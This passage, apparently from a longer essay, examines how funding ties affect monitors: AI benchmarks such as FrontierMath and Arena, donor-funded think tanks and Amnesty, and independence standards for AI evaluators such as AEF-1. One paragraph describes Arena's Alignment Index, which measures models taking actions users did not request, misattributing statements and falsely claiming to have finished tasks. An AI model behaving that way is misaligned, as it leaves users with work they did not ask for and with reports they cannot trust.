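One counterexample is *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies*, which pooled 49 animal studies of statins, drugs that lower cholesterol, and found that the independent studies reported larger benefits than the sponsored ones. One possible reason is that a company deciding whether to pay for human trials wants to know early if a drug will fail. Even so, 18 of 19 sponsored studies drew conclusions favourable to the drug, compared with 21 of 28 independent ones.

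The closest parallel in AI is a developer testing its own model, or commissioning a test after deciding what to test and under what conditions. Readers of the test report should check what the model was compared with and whether the numbers fully support the conclusion.

### When a company pays for the test itself

A developer can also fund the test that will be used to compare its models with its rivals'. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 advanced mathematics problems. OpenAI has access to the problems and solutions, except for a set of 50 for which it would receive only the problems. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

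Epoch AI disclosed its partnership with OpenAI in stages. When it announced FrontierMath in November 2024, it did not name OpenAI, because their agreement required the company's permission. Epoch AI had already asked for permission but received it only ahead of the announcement of OpenAI's o3 model. It then disclosed the partnership but did not explain until later who owned the problems or who could see the solutions. Many of the mathematicians who had written problems did not know about the arrangement, although the agreement had allowed Epoch AI to tell them that an AI company was paying.

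A developer that holds the solutions could train a model on them, or use the problems to choose between versions of a model, and its competitors could not. The payment gave OpenAI a possible advantage on the test even if Epoch AI graded every model honestly. None of this is evidence that OpenAI misused the solutions.

Withholding 50 solutions gives outsiders a partial check, because a model trained on the other 250 solutions should do noticeably worse on these. The check is fairly weak because, if a model's true success rate were 25% on both sets, chance alone could easily make its two scores differ by up to 13 percentage points. OpenAI could also have hired mathematicians to solve the 50 problems. Withholding test material is an incomplete remedy in theory too. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated a market of AI developers, evaluators and users.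 Private test material brought scores closer to user satisfaction on most benchmarks but moved them further from it on a few. They offer the simulation's results as hypotheses, not as predictions.

Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to disclose both publicly from the outset. Readers would learn of such a deal sooner, but another company could still own a test used to measure that company.

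Epoch AI says that good problems are expensive to make, so it approached several potential funders before OpenAI. In *The Benchmark Ceiling*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) explain why such funding might be scarce. Everyone who relies on a benchmark gains from its accuracy, but its maker can collect only a fraction of that value, so it will spend less on accuracy than would be best for society. AI developers can fill the gap because they have the money and a use for the test. Esposito and Zhang's own evidence that expert test-writers are scarce comes from an interested source, micro1, a platform that supplies such experts.

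### Picking the best of many private scores

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, ranks AI models by public vote. Visitors see answers from two unnamed models and choose the better one, and Arena turns the votes into scores. On the usual scale, a model that scores 100 points higher than another would win about 64% of their contests.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) alleged that Arena let a few large companies test many unreleased models in private and publish only the best score. For January to March 2025, it counted 27 private models from Meta, which released Llama 4 shortly afterward, and 10 from Google. It found none from academic laboratories.

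Picking the best of several scores inflates the result because every score contains some luck. Singh and colleagues showed this by entering two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069. Four other models ranked between them. In a simulation they found much larger gains, but they report the size inconsistently, as about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another.

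Arena replied that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores unrelated to its real data. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said this shrinks to nothing as new votes come in. It also said that the two copies' margins of error overlapped, that its testing policy had been public since March 2024, and that any developer could submit as many models as its capacity allowed.

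A rough calculation from the copies' margins of error supports Arena's position on the role of luck. The margins are about 21 points either way. If they are 95% intervals, the best of ten identical copies would score about 17 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 22 points. New votes would gradually remove this error, but the press would already have reported the first scores.

Developers do not normally submit identical copies, however. Singh and colleagues also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine other models between them. Some of that gap may reflect a real preference among voters, which would remain if new votes were collected. Arena considers testing different versions useful because it helps developers find their best model. Singh and colleagues worry that developers end up tuning models to Arena's voters without making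 them better at anything else. Meta's entry of Llama 4 gives some support to this worry. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, Arena said that Meta should have made clearer that the entry was customised to appeal to human voters. Arena also added the publicly available version to the rankings.

Arena's first reply to the paper also disappointed Willison. Arena stressed that it published scores only for models that companies released. Willison pointed out that this did not address the problem of a company testing dozens of models and releasing the one that scored best.

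The critics also had an interest in the outcome. Most of them worked for Cohere, an AI company that competes on the leaderboard, and they began the study after its models seemed to appear in fewer contests than they should. They disclosed this. Arena countered that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI, although some of the nine were part of the researchers' own experiment.

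Arena launched its paid service, AI Evaluations, in September 2025, five months after Singh and colleagues published their paper, so fees from the service cannot explain the disputed practices. The researchers suggest that some of the problems grew out of successive concessions to large developers. Arena needed those developers' popular models because visitors came to compare them. A monitored company can thus gain favourable terms from a monitor it doesn't pay.

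The version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025 kept the central claim that private testing biases the scores. Arena promised to label a score provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. Arena's policy, updated in April 2026, requires a developer to confirm in writing that the model it tested is the one it will release, and Arena removes the model from the leaderboard if the two differ. This rule addresses the kind of substitution seen with Llama 4, but it would not stop a developer from testing 20 models and releasing the winner. An earlier version of the rules, LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, explicitly allowed developers to test several variants before release.

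### Selling products to the companies being judged

Arena now has a much larger financial stake in its relations with AI developers. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, June 2026) reported that its annualised revenue had reached $100 million. The money comes from AI Evaluations, which sells detailed performance data to developers and to businesses that use AI. Arena's chief executive acknowledged that this income depends on how much customers use the service and is not recurring. A dissatisfied developer could therefore cut its spending without waiting for a contract to end.

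Arena's other customers may push it toward accuracy. A business choosing a model for its own work wants an accurate ranking, and would have little reason to keep paying for one skewed in developers' favor. Arena's incentives depend on the balance between these two groups, so the share of revenue that comes from developers is more informative than the total.

In October 2026 Arena raised $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation from investors including Lightspeed Venture Partners, Khosla Ventures and Salesforce Ventures, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). The Moody's study suggests that readers could also check whether any of these investors own shares in the companies Arena ranks.

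Along with the investment, Arena announced a new ranking, the Alignment Index, which measures whether models take actions users did not request, attribute statements to the wrong source, or falsely claim to have finished a task. According to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), Arena said that the world needed a neutral third party to test AI and that it was beginning to take on that role. Several OpenAI models were near the top of the preliminary ranking, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came sixth. OpenAI's models may have behaved better, so this order is not evidence of favouritism. Testing for favouritism would require knowing how much each developer pays Arena and comparing the ranking with one from an evaluator that sells nothing to those developers.

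Other evaluators have similar ties. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a paper on the risks of private evaluation, discusses the leaderboard of Scale AI, a company known for supplying training data to AI developers. Such a supplier could end up ranking models trained partly on its own data, and high rankings for those models would also advertise the data.

Selling a product can also give an evaluator a reason to exaggerate danger. Apollo Research plans to sell its monitoring tools to companies whose models it may also test. A harsh report could lose Apollo a sale to the developer it criticizes, but an alarming finding about AI agents in general could persuade many other companies that they need monitoring. Whether any bias would make Apollo's findings too reassuring or too alarming therefore depends on which finding would help sell the product, and can't be inferred just from the fact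 that it sells to AI companies.

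## What happens when donors or governments pay

A company that pays for its own evaluation wants a particular verdict, but most donors don't ask for one. A foundation or ministry decides which subjects and groups to fund, and every few years it decides whether to renew the funding. These decisions can change what a whole field publishes even if the donor never comments on a report.

Suppose a donor supports 100 monitors, half of which share its views. At each renewal, it keeps 90% of the monitors that agree with it and 70% of the others. After five renewals, about 30 monitors that agree with the donor and about eight that don't would remain, so nearly four in five would share its views through selection alone. Influence is a separate effect, which begins when people who expect a renewal decision start to think about it while they write.

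### Self-censorship in nuclear policy analysis

Self-censorship means avoiding a topic or softening a conclusion, without being asked to, because of how someone might react. It is hard to observe because outsiders can't compare a published report with the one its author decided not to write, and a donor who never complains leaves no correspondence to find. Even the author may not know whether they dropped a topic for lack of time or for fear of losing a grant.

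In *No such thing as a free donation?*, Egeland and Pelopidas (2022) studied grants for research on nuclear weapons policy by interviewing nine current or former think-tank analysts and four grant managers in 2020 and 2021. The grant managers had worked for two governments that rely on nuclear deterrence, a weapons contractor and a foundation.

All but one or two of the analysts admitted to censoring themselves. When asked about avoiding topics that donors or managers would dislike, one answered "all the time". The grant managers' answers are especially useful because analysts could be wrong about what donors want. The contractor's manager had little interest in the research, but hoped recipients would hesitate to contradict the company's interests. A former manager at a foreign ministry described the power to refuse future funding as the ministry's main deterrent. Another, from a defence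 ministry, thought funding potential critics was a good way to avoid a debate.

Direct censorship seemed to be rarer. One researcher recalled that a director cancelled a project under pressure from its main funder. Another said a government bankrupted their think tank by suddenly withdrawing its money in response to critical work on deterrence. Both accounts are anonymous and give only one side, so outsiders can't check them.

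The interviews show that self-censorship happens and that some funders hope for it, but not how common it is, because Egeland and Pelopidas found some interviewees through other interviewees and did not try to build a representative sample.

The analysts disagreed about whether having several donors helps. One found that it gave researchers more freedom. Another said that donors with conflicting interests had pushed the analysis toward a bland consensus. Spreading funding across donors, which lowers the concentration index, may therefore do more to help a monitor survive than to keep its conclusions sharp. One analyst was somewhat reassured that their main funder could not easily withdraw its money.

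### Funding and opinion at think tanks

Egeland and Pelopidas also looked at who funds 45 of the world's leading foreign policy and defence think tanks. They started with 53 from a University of Pennsylvania ranking, dropped seven that disclosed too little, and excluded one as too specialised. Of the 45, 58% listed funding from companies that make or maintain nuclear weapon systems, 91% from governments that rely on nuclear deterrence, and 56% from both.

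They conclude that every think tank in the sample took money from at least one of these sources. Their percentages account for only about 42 of the 45 think tanks, and the other three may be government institutes, as several in the sample are. The criterion is also easy to meet. The study counts 39 states as relying on nuclear deterrence, including all 29 members NATO had in 2019, so a small gift from the Danish foreign ministry would be enough.

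The Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, which the ranking placed first for defence, disclosed between $1.6 million and $3.6 million from nuclear weapons companies in one year. The range is wide because many think tanks report gifts only in broad bands.

The survey did not measure whether this money changed anything the think tanks published, and its sample included too few unfunded think tanks for a comparison. It also left out donors who favour disarmament, whose contributions Egeland and Pelopidas believe are comparatively tiny. They think their evidence makes the link between funding and opinion plausible but does not prove it. Egeland and Pelopidas write in *Nuclear weapons stakeholders threaten independent analysis* that their own research programme refuses money from those with a stake in nuclear weapons, so they have taken a side in the dispute they study.

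Their main conclusion is that donors have the most influence through selection, or "perspective filtering". Funders seldom change analysts' minds, but they help decide which analysts have jobs.

Filtering could also explain a finding in *Defense contractor funded think tanks dominate Ukraine debate* (Freeman, 2023), a report for the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank. Freeman found a clear correlation between arms-industry funding and the policies that think tanks recommended on Ukraine, but did not try to establish a cause. Arms companies might have changed those recommendations, or they might have chosen think tanks that already supported military aid. Similarly, researchers writing in Responsible Statecraft (2021) said they didn't know how millions of dollars had affected think tanks' work on nuclear policy, partly because few think tanks disclose who paid for a particular report.

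Government money can determine whom a monitor watches. C4ADS, an American nonprofit known for tracing sanctions evasion, received about 89% of its 2021 revenue directly from the US federal government, according to *How Watchdogs are Silenced* (Poulson, 2023). One of its grants was for work related to a law on sanctions against American adversaries. C4ADS's findings about Russia or North Korea may all be correct, but the group is unlikely to examine American conduct as closely.

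Poulson, who runs a small investigative nonprofit called Tech Inquiry, claims more broadly that watchdogs fall silent about the interests of their friends and donors. The evidence is a series of cases in which groups declined to comment or did not criticise an ally. Legal caution, loyalty to colleagues or a shortage of staff could produce the same silence. Poulson also describes two news organisations funded by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried. After US prosecutors charged him with fraud, ProPublica said it would return his donation, and The Intercept, which had received $500,000 of a $4 million grant, described the grant as suspended. Both organisations lost funding, but that is not evidence that either had changed its coverage to please him.

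### Does Amnesty International follow severity or attention?

Human rights reporting is easier to test because researchers can compare what a monitor published with how bad conditions were. *Transnational Information Politics* (Ron, Ramos and Rodgers, 2005) counted 10,075 background reports and 3,208 press releases that Amnesty International published on 148 countries from 1986 to 2000. The background reports are long and aimed at specialists.

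A simple comparison suggests that Amnesty's coverage depended on more than severity. Of the ten countries with the deadliest armed conflicts, only Rwanda was also among those Amnesty covered most. Amnesty issued more press releases about the United States than about any other country.

Ron and colleagues then used a regression, a statistical method that estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. They measured repression on a five-point scale. One version of the scale came from Amnesty's own annual reports, which risks circularity, so the version based on US State Department reports is the better test. Their coefficients convert into these approximate differences for countries that were otherwise alike, including in how much Amnesty had published about them the year before:

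| Difference between countries | Background reports | Press releases |
|---|---|---|
| One step more repressive | 26% more | 73% more |
| One more human rights article a year in both *The Economist* and *Newsweek* | no clear difference | 26% more |
| An economy twice as large | no clear difference | 12% more |

The severity of repression clearly mattered, but about two and a half extra articles a year in each magazine were associated with as many additional press releases as a one-step increase on the repression scale. US military aid to a country was associated with slightly more background reports, though that result changed with the statistical method.

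Amnesty may also have caused some of the coverage it seemed to follow. In monthly data, the researchers found that press releases and media coverage each predicted the other. *I Am Shocked, Shocked To Learn That Human Rights Reporting is Political*, a post on the blog Duck of Minerva, gives the example of Darfur, where the first journalist to report on the war had read an Amnesty report published six months earlier.

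The study has no measure of donations, so it can't directly show whether Amnesty followed donors. The evidence about money comes from 68 interviews with staff at Amnesty and Human Rights Watch. Some said that working on prominent countries brought in donations, and one manager described spending part of that money on countries the public knew less about. Work on famous abuses may therefore have helped fund some reporting on obscure ones. Staff also had reasons unrelated to money for working on prominent countries, such as the example that powerful states set for others. *When do opportunities become trade-offs for social movement organizations?* (Rodgers, 2009) found that both organisations had adapted their structures and advocacy to the demands of the global media.

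All of this concerns how much Amnesty published, not whether it told the truth. Hill, Moore and Mukherjee (2013), in *Information Politics Versus Organizational Incentives*, examined whether Amnesty exaggerated. They argued that media coverage pressures it to comment even when its information is poor, while having more local human rights groups gives it better information. Nobody can observe exaggeration directly, so they used a model to estimate its probability from conditions like these. The results supported both arguments but suggested that Amnesty rarely exaggerated.

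That estimate depends on the model being right, because the researchers had no independent measure of the true level of abuse to check it against. Even so, the two studies together suggest that attention skewed Amnesty's choice of subjects much more than the accuracy of its reports. A reader can reasonably trust an Amnesty report on a country, but a large number of reports doesn't necessarily mean that the country is among the worst.

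### The end of the US-Korea Institute

In April 2018, South Korea's government announced that it would stop funding the US-Korea Institute at Johns Hopkins University's School of Advanced International Studies. The institute hosted 38 North, a website that monitors North Korea's weapons programmes, partly with commercial satellite images. Seoul had been paying about 2 billion won ($1.87 million) a year through the Korea Institute for International Economic Policy (KIEP), a state research body. A KIEP official said this was about 60% of the budget (Kim Bo-eun, 2018, *Disputed US think tank to close in May*), but a source told Cha (2018, *SAIS Think Tank to Close Doors after 12 Years*) that it was three-quarters or more.

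KIEP cited lax accounting and a lack of transparency in how the institute chose visiting scholars and interns. South Korean lawmakers had raised such problems since 2014, and parliament had approved the 2018 money on condition that the institute become more transparent. In Choi's *South Korean gov't at odds with US think tank* (2018), an official also complained that the institute had refused to tell KIEP about projects worth $80,000. According to NK News' *Blue House denies role in decision to cut funds* (2018), President Moon Jae-in's office denied any part in the decision and called the institute's work over the past decade "insignificant".

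The institute described an attempted takeover. Its chairman, Robert Gallucci, a former US negotiator with North Korea, said Korean officials had told him in writing and in person to dismiss the director, Jae Ku, or lose all the funding. When Ku agreed to take a sabbatical, they allegedly asked for the assistant director, Jenny Town, to be removed too. Gallucci carried out an audit and found no mismanagement. Ku accepted that KIEP had every right to stop paying, but in a statement quoted in *Seoul's handling of US think tank 'appalling'* (Kim Jae-kyoung, 2018), he objected to its demands over staff and to rules that he said would have given it control of the institute's management.

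Some of these claims are compatible, because the institute could have sent thousands of pages without giving lawmakers the figures they wanted. Lawmakers complained of receiving two pages of accounts, while Ku said he had sent KIEP 3,000 to 5,000 pages a year. A KIEP official replied that only two of the pages dealt with accounting and the rest were newsletters and columns.

The motive is harder to establish. Ku suspected that Moon's liberal government took him for a conservative because a politician from an earlier conservative administration had been a visiting scholar at the institute. But Korea JoongAng Daily's *Johns Hopkins dust-up* pointed out that a close aide to Moon had also done research there. A commentary in The Korea Times (2018) traced the decision to years of complaints from lawmakers who thought the institute was a waste of money. Poor accounting and a political wish to replace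 the director could both have contributed.

Neither side claimed that Seoul objected to anything 38 North had published. An aide to one of the institute's critics in parliament even called the website the institute's only significant achievement. But Town had co-founded 38 North, so the alleged demand for her removal would have affected the website as well as the institute.

The institute closed, but 38 North survived. It had raised $2 million from the Carnegie Corporation and the MacArthur Foundation. On 1 June 2018 it moved with Town and its other founder, Joel Wit, to the Stimson Center, another Washington research organisation, where it was still publishing years later.

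The public learned of the demands because Gallucci refused them. If he had quietly replaced Ku and Town, the institute might have kept its funding, and outsiders would have seen only a change of staff. Known cases of pressure are therefore a poor guide to how often pressure works.

### The cut to Yale's Humanitarian Research Lab

When the US State Department cut ties with Yale's Humanitarian Research Lab in 2025, it put the lab's past work and its future at risk. The lab started in 2022 with $6 million in federal funding, according to Yale Daily News' *Efforts to find missing Ukrainian children sustained by individual donors*. It led research for the Conflict Observatory, a State Department programme that used satellite images and biometric data to document Russian war crimes, including the deportation of Ukrainian children.

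US officials ended the contract for Yale's research on Ukrainian children deported to Russia, and in February the researchers lost access to their database, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Trump administration cuts funding for initiative tracking Russian abductions of Ukrainian children*. Euromaidan Press' *US cuts funding for Yale research about Ukrainian children deportations to Russia* (2025) reported that, according to the lab's director, this cut them off from a three-year archive. Some lawmakers feared the archive had been deleted. Michigan Public's *Trump admin. cuts funding for program that tracked Ukrainian children abducted* (2025) quoted the official reply that the data still existed and was not missing.

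Data that nobody outside government can open is not much more useful to prosecutors and researchers tracing children than lost data. Human Rights Watch's *Trump Administration Shutters Research Lab Tracking Stolen Ukrainian Children* (2025) warned that the US government might have compromised evidence of war crimes. By June the lab had transferred its data to the State Department and Ukraine's government, according to The Kyiv Independent's *With only 2 weeks of funding left, US group tracking Russian abduction*.

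State Department spokeswoman Tammy Bruce explained the cut by saying that officials had reviewed many grants to see whether each "worked within our framework of what was in America's interest", according to the Washington Examiner's *State Department cuts funding for program tracking abducted Ukrainian children*. That reason had nothing to do with the quality of the research. Several related programmes also lost their funding, so the cut is weak evidence that anyone was punishing the lab for a finding. The previous administration presumably also had the national interest in mind when it started the programme, but the new one judged that interest differently.

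Private donations kept the lab open past 1 July, when its director had expected to lay off the staff. About seven months after the cut, the staff hoped to continue until January 2026. A second kind of funder made it possible for the lab to survive, as it had for 38 North. But 38 North already had its foundation money when its host closed, while the lab had to raise money in an emergency and had lost control of its records.

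### How well donor funding lives up to its promise

The main argument for donor funding is that a monitor can publish bad news because the party it monitors can't dismiss it or hire another. Donors can also pay for work that has no obvious customer, such as counting civilian deaths.

Amnesty's record supports this argument. Neither Amnesty nor Human Rights Watch accepts money from governments, a policy that an Oxfam blog post attributes to their wish to criticise governments openly. Amnesty's many press releases about the United States would have been riskier for a group that depended on American grants. By contrast, Ron and colleagues note that large humanitarian agencies get much of their money from governments, under contracts that typically specify the country where they must spend it.

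The nuclear interviews show that the argument that donor funding frees monitors fails when the donor stands to gain or lose from their findings. A weapons contractor that funds a think tank isn't hiring it to evaluate the company, but it still has a financial interest in what the think tank recommends, so its motive is much the same as a client's.

Foundations with no financial interest can still want results. According to the Wilson Center, the W. Alton Jones and Ford foundations withdrew from nuclear security work because they saw little chance of changing policy, and the Hewlett and MacArthur foundations later left the field for lack of measurable progress. These foundations judged their grants by whether policy changed, which is a poor measure of whether the research was accurate. A monitor that depends on such donors has a reason to claim influence and to choose subjects on which governments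 might act.

A monitor that is free to publish bad news may still feel pressure not to publish good news. Donors who give money to reduce a danger may lose interest in a monitor that finds the danger is small, and the monitor can see this without being threatened. Critics raise the same concern about donors to AI watchdogs. Donors who benefit from existing policy can create the opposite pressure, because they would welcome reassuring findings.

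### Telling selection from influence

Studies of donor and government funding rely on interviews, correlations and individual cases. None randomly changed who chose and paid the monitors, as researchers did with pollution auditors in the Gujarat experiment. The evidence shows that donors affect which questions monitors ask and which monitors survive, but it is uncertain how often money changes the monitors' answers.

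One way to find out is to follow the same monitor before and after a grant. If it already held the donor's view, the grant went to a sympathetic group. If its findings moved toward the donor's view only after the money arrived, influence becomes more likely. Other things change over time too, so the test needs a second monitor that measures the same quantity but did not receive the grant:

Estimated effect of the grant = (A₂ − A₁) − (B₂ − B₁)

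Here A₁ and A₂ are the funded monitor's findings before and after the grant, and B₁ and B₂ are the other monitor's findings at the same times. Suppose both groups count the deaths from the same air strikes. The funded group's count rises from 100 to 130 and the other's from 90 to 100. New evidence that reached both groups would explain a rise of about 10, which leaves 20 that might be due to the grant. The grant can't have caused the gap of 10 that existed before it, though that gap may be why the donor chose that group.

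Even the remaining 20 could have an innocent explanation. A grant pays for investigators, who may find deaths the group had missed. Checking the additional cases against hospital or burial records would help distinguish better research from exaggeration. The donor might also have picked a group whose estimates were already rising. A donor with more qualified applicants than money could avoid that problem by choosing among them by lot, much like the Gujarat design.

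Differently funded monitors are easier to compare when they use the same scale, as the two repression scores in the Amnesty study do. One score is based on reports by Amnesty, which refuses government money, and the other on reports by the US State Department. If the State Department consistently rated American allies as less repressive than Amnesty did, that would suggest a bias in one of them. It would not show whether the department had hired people who sympathised with those allies or had pressured its analysts. Pressure would be the more likely explanation if the two scores for a country had agreed for years and then separated soon after it became an ally, with the same analysts writing the reports.

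## How to judge the rules meant to keep a monitor independent

Most monitors have a written policy for handling pressure from companies, customers and donors. These policies differ greatly in strength, and a long one can be weaker than a short one. Six questions are useful for comparing them:

1. Who has editorial control? If a funder or the monitored party can rewrite or block a report, the other rules matter little.
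2. What may the subject redact? A company that opens its records needs some way to protect secrets. The policy should list the permitted grounds, set a deadline, and let the monitor tell readers when a redaction affects a conclusion.
3. Does pay depend on the findings? Pay here includes future contracts, free services and jobs as well as fees.
4. Which ties must the monitor disclose, and which require recusal, meaning that the person stays off the project? Disclosure leaves the tie in place, and readers have to judge how much it matters.
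5. How far back do ties count, and do they include jobs that someone hopes to get?
6. Who enforces the rules, and what can they do to a monitor that breaks them?

### What auditors and medical journals require

Financial auditing is a natural comparison because companies usually pay the auditors who check their accounts. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, prohibits audit fees that depend on the outcome. Members of an audit team and their spouses, partners and dependants may not own shares in the client. An auditor who used to work for the client can't help audit any period in which they worked there. Under American accountants' professional code, a team member who begins discussing a job with the client must report the talks and leave the audit until they end.

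The SEC also tests ties that its specific rules miss by considering whether a reasonable investor who knew all the facts would think the auditor capable of impartial judgement. In 2016 the accounting firm Ernst & Young agreed to pay $9.3 million to settle SEC charges over two audits in which partners had grown too close to client executives. One partner was in a romantic relationship with the client's chief accounting officer.

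Medical journals rely more on disclosure. Bak-Coleman (2026) points out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the conflict-of-interest policy of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors is only about a page long. The committee's disclosure form covers the previous 36 months, while PNAS, a general science journal, counts the previous 48. Panels that write treatment guidelines can be stricter. Two American heart associations treat a tie to the maker of a competing drug as relevant, and a panellist with such a tie may join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations.

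Journals mostly trust authors to declare their own conflicts of interest, but outsiders can check some of what American doctors declare, because drug companies must report their payments to doctors in a public database. In 2018 *The New York Times* and ProPublica reported that José Baselga, a leading cancer researcher, had failed to disclose millions of dollars in industry payments in dozens of articles. He resigned from his hospital post within days. AI companies have no similar duty to report what they give evaluators.

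### AEF-1

The AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, a standard and checklist for third-party evaluations, on 4 December 2025. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, which is a network of twelve organisations. Evaluators therefore wrote these rules for themselves. An evaluator fills in the checklist for a particular evaluation and can publish it with the results.

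Section 2.2 requires that the system provider, the company whose AI is under evaluation, did not exercise organisational or financial control over the evaluator. As worded, this would not rule out the company paying the evaluator a fee or giving it free computing, unless that gave the company control.

Section 2.4 requires the evaluator to clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation. These include any shares that the system provider or a competitor holds in the evaluator, and any staff on the evaluation who "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". The rules on shares also cover those held directly by a spouse, partner or dependant.

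AEF-1 therefore prohibits control by the evaluated company but handles most personal ties through disclosure, as journals do:

| Tie to the subject | AEF-1 | US auditors | Medical journals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current job | Disclose | Not allowed | Disclose |
| Past job | No specific question | May not audit the period they worked there | Disclose, often for three years |
| Talks about a job | No specific question | Report the talks and leave the audit | Usually no specific question |
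| Shares held by a spouse or dependant | Disclose | Not allowed for the audit team | Varies by journal |

The biggest difference is enforcement. A public board inspects American audit firms and can punish them, and journals can correct or retract articles. Nobody has comparable power over an evaluator that fills in the AEF-1 checklist badly, although readers and other evaluators can criticise it.

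### The Forum's conditions for embedded evaluators

The AI Evaluator Forum's September 2026 letter goes further than AEF-1 on money. It says embedded evaluators should not be owned or governed by frontier AI companies, or have "other significant commercial business" with them. It also says evaluators should have full editorial control and be able to speak directly to the company's board, and that companies should host several evaluators and encourage them to publish their disagreements.

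The letter also limits redaction. A company should have a limited time to request redactions, and should request them only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security or public safety. Avoiding embarrassment is not a listed reason. However, people could disagree about which interests are "critical", and intellectual property could cover much of what an AI company knows.

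The condition on commercial business would affect some existing evaluators. Apollo Research could hardly embed with a company that was also a major buyer of its monitoring software. Anthropic said in October 2026 that it was working with METR, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture. Accenture also helps businesses adopt Anthropic's models, under a partnership the two companies announced in December 2025. Accenture could put the evaluators in a separate unit, but the arrangement would still seem to conflict with the Forum's condition. Anthropic is free to ignore that condition, since the letter has no legal force.

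The people who signed the letter have interests too. They include the head of Transluce and a member of METR's policy staff, and a rule against outside business would favour nonprofits like theirs over consulting companies. The evidence on client payment still supports the rule, but the signers would probably have been slower to propose limits on donations.

### METR's "reasonable person" test

METR's conflict-of-interest policy includes a thought experiment, which Bak-Coleman quotes. Staff write down the potential conflicts of everyone working on a risk assessment and how each person contributed. They then consider whether a reasonable person outside METR who read this would have "materially less trust in the assessment".

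This test can catch ties that a checklist omits, such as a close friendship or a job offer. It also accounts for each person's role, because a conflict matters more for someone who made the main estimate than for someone who proofread the report. The SEC's test also depends on how an imagined outsider would react, but the SEC can overrule an auditor who misjudges that reaction. METR predicts the outsider's reaction to its own conflicts. It can let real outsiders judge them by publishing the details, and it publishes some of them.

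The test Bak-Coleman quotes from METR's policy is also limited because it covers only staff. Everyone on a project could pass it while readers still had doubts about the donors. Bak-Coleman compares AI evaluation to a world in which people who had invested in BP and Shell funded charities that in turn funded groups evaluating the oil companies. He thinks many people would distrust such groups.

### Bak-Coleman's objections to AEF-1

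People involved with the Forum responded to Bak-Coleman's first post by pointing him to AEF-1. In December 2026 he replied that the standard was full of loopholes. He imagined a man who gives his shares in an AI company to his sister and leaves to start an evaluation group. The group's donor also invests in the company. While the man is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a well-paid job there. According to Bak-Coleman, no specific question in the AEF-1 checklist would reveal any of these conflicts.

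**Recent employment.** The word "simultaneously" supports this objection, because someone who left an AI company last week could truthfully answer no. Bak-Coleman gives the example of Tom Cunningham, who left OpenAI for METR and is credited in a METR report that evaluated OpenAI and other companies. Luke Hewitt advised OpenAI on the risk of AI persuasion and later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated OpenAI's GPT-4o. Bak-Coleman doesn't show that either tie changed a finding.

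The general duty in section 2.4 to disclose potential conflicts is broad enough to cover recent jobs and consulting, so the gap is mainly in the checklist. The gap still matters because people filling in a form tend to answer only the questions on it. The Forum could close it by asking about the previous three or four years. A ban on former employees would be harder to justify, since they may be among the few outsiders who understand a company's systems.

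**Pending job offers.** The checklist has no specific question about these either, though the general duty should cover them. A job offer can be more worrying than a past job because the evaluator still has something to gain or lose. Auditors have to step aside while an offer is pending, and AEF-1 could adopt the same rule with little disruption, since job negotiations rarely last long.

**Friends and family.** AEF-1's rule on shares covers much the same relatives as the SEC's rule for auditors. But the SEC also covers an auditor's parents, siblings and grown children if their jobs give them influence over the client's accounts. Gyges argues that auditors' rules would probably require METR to recuse itself from evaluating Anthropic, citing METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The Ernst & Young case supports him if an evaluator is very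 close to someone whose work they are judging. Knowing people in the same industry wouldn't normally disqualify an auditor, though, and METR's disclosure is too general to show which situation applies.

**Ties to competitors.** Section 2.2 would not prevent OpenAI from controlling an evaluator that assesses Anthropic, or the reverse. OpenAI has chosen Goodfire, an interpretability company in which Anthropic invested in 2025, as an embedded evaluator. If Anthropic still owns those shares, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose them but would allow it to keep evaluating OpenAI. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the announcements don't indicate whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. A rival's investment could make an evaluator too harsh rather than too lenient.

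An evaluator that hopes to be invited back may soften its report. Disclosure can't remove this incentive, and Bak-Coleman is right that AEF-1 doesn't solve the problem. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, so it could keep working if it lost one of them, but it has few alternatives. The Forum's later letter calls for protection against retaliatory lawsuits and loss of funding, but it doesn't explicitly require companies to renew access after a critical report. A fixed-term agreement would help until it expired, provided the company couldn't end it early because of a finding.

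**Donors' stakes.** Bak-Coleman objects that donors can own undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The questions about shares cover the evaluator's staff and companies that own part of the evaluator, so a donor's investments could easily go unmentioned. Jaan Tallinn, for example, funds AI monitors and has also invested in AI companies. Such a donor could profit from a reassuring report but might also welcome an alarming one if it drew attention to a danger he worries about. Disclosure would reveal the conflict of interest, but not whether it influenced the report or in which direction.

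### METR's assessment of Anthropic

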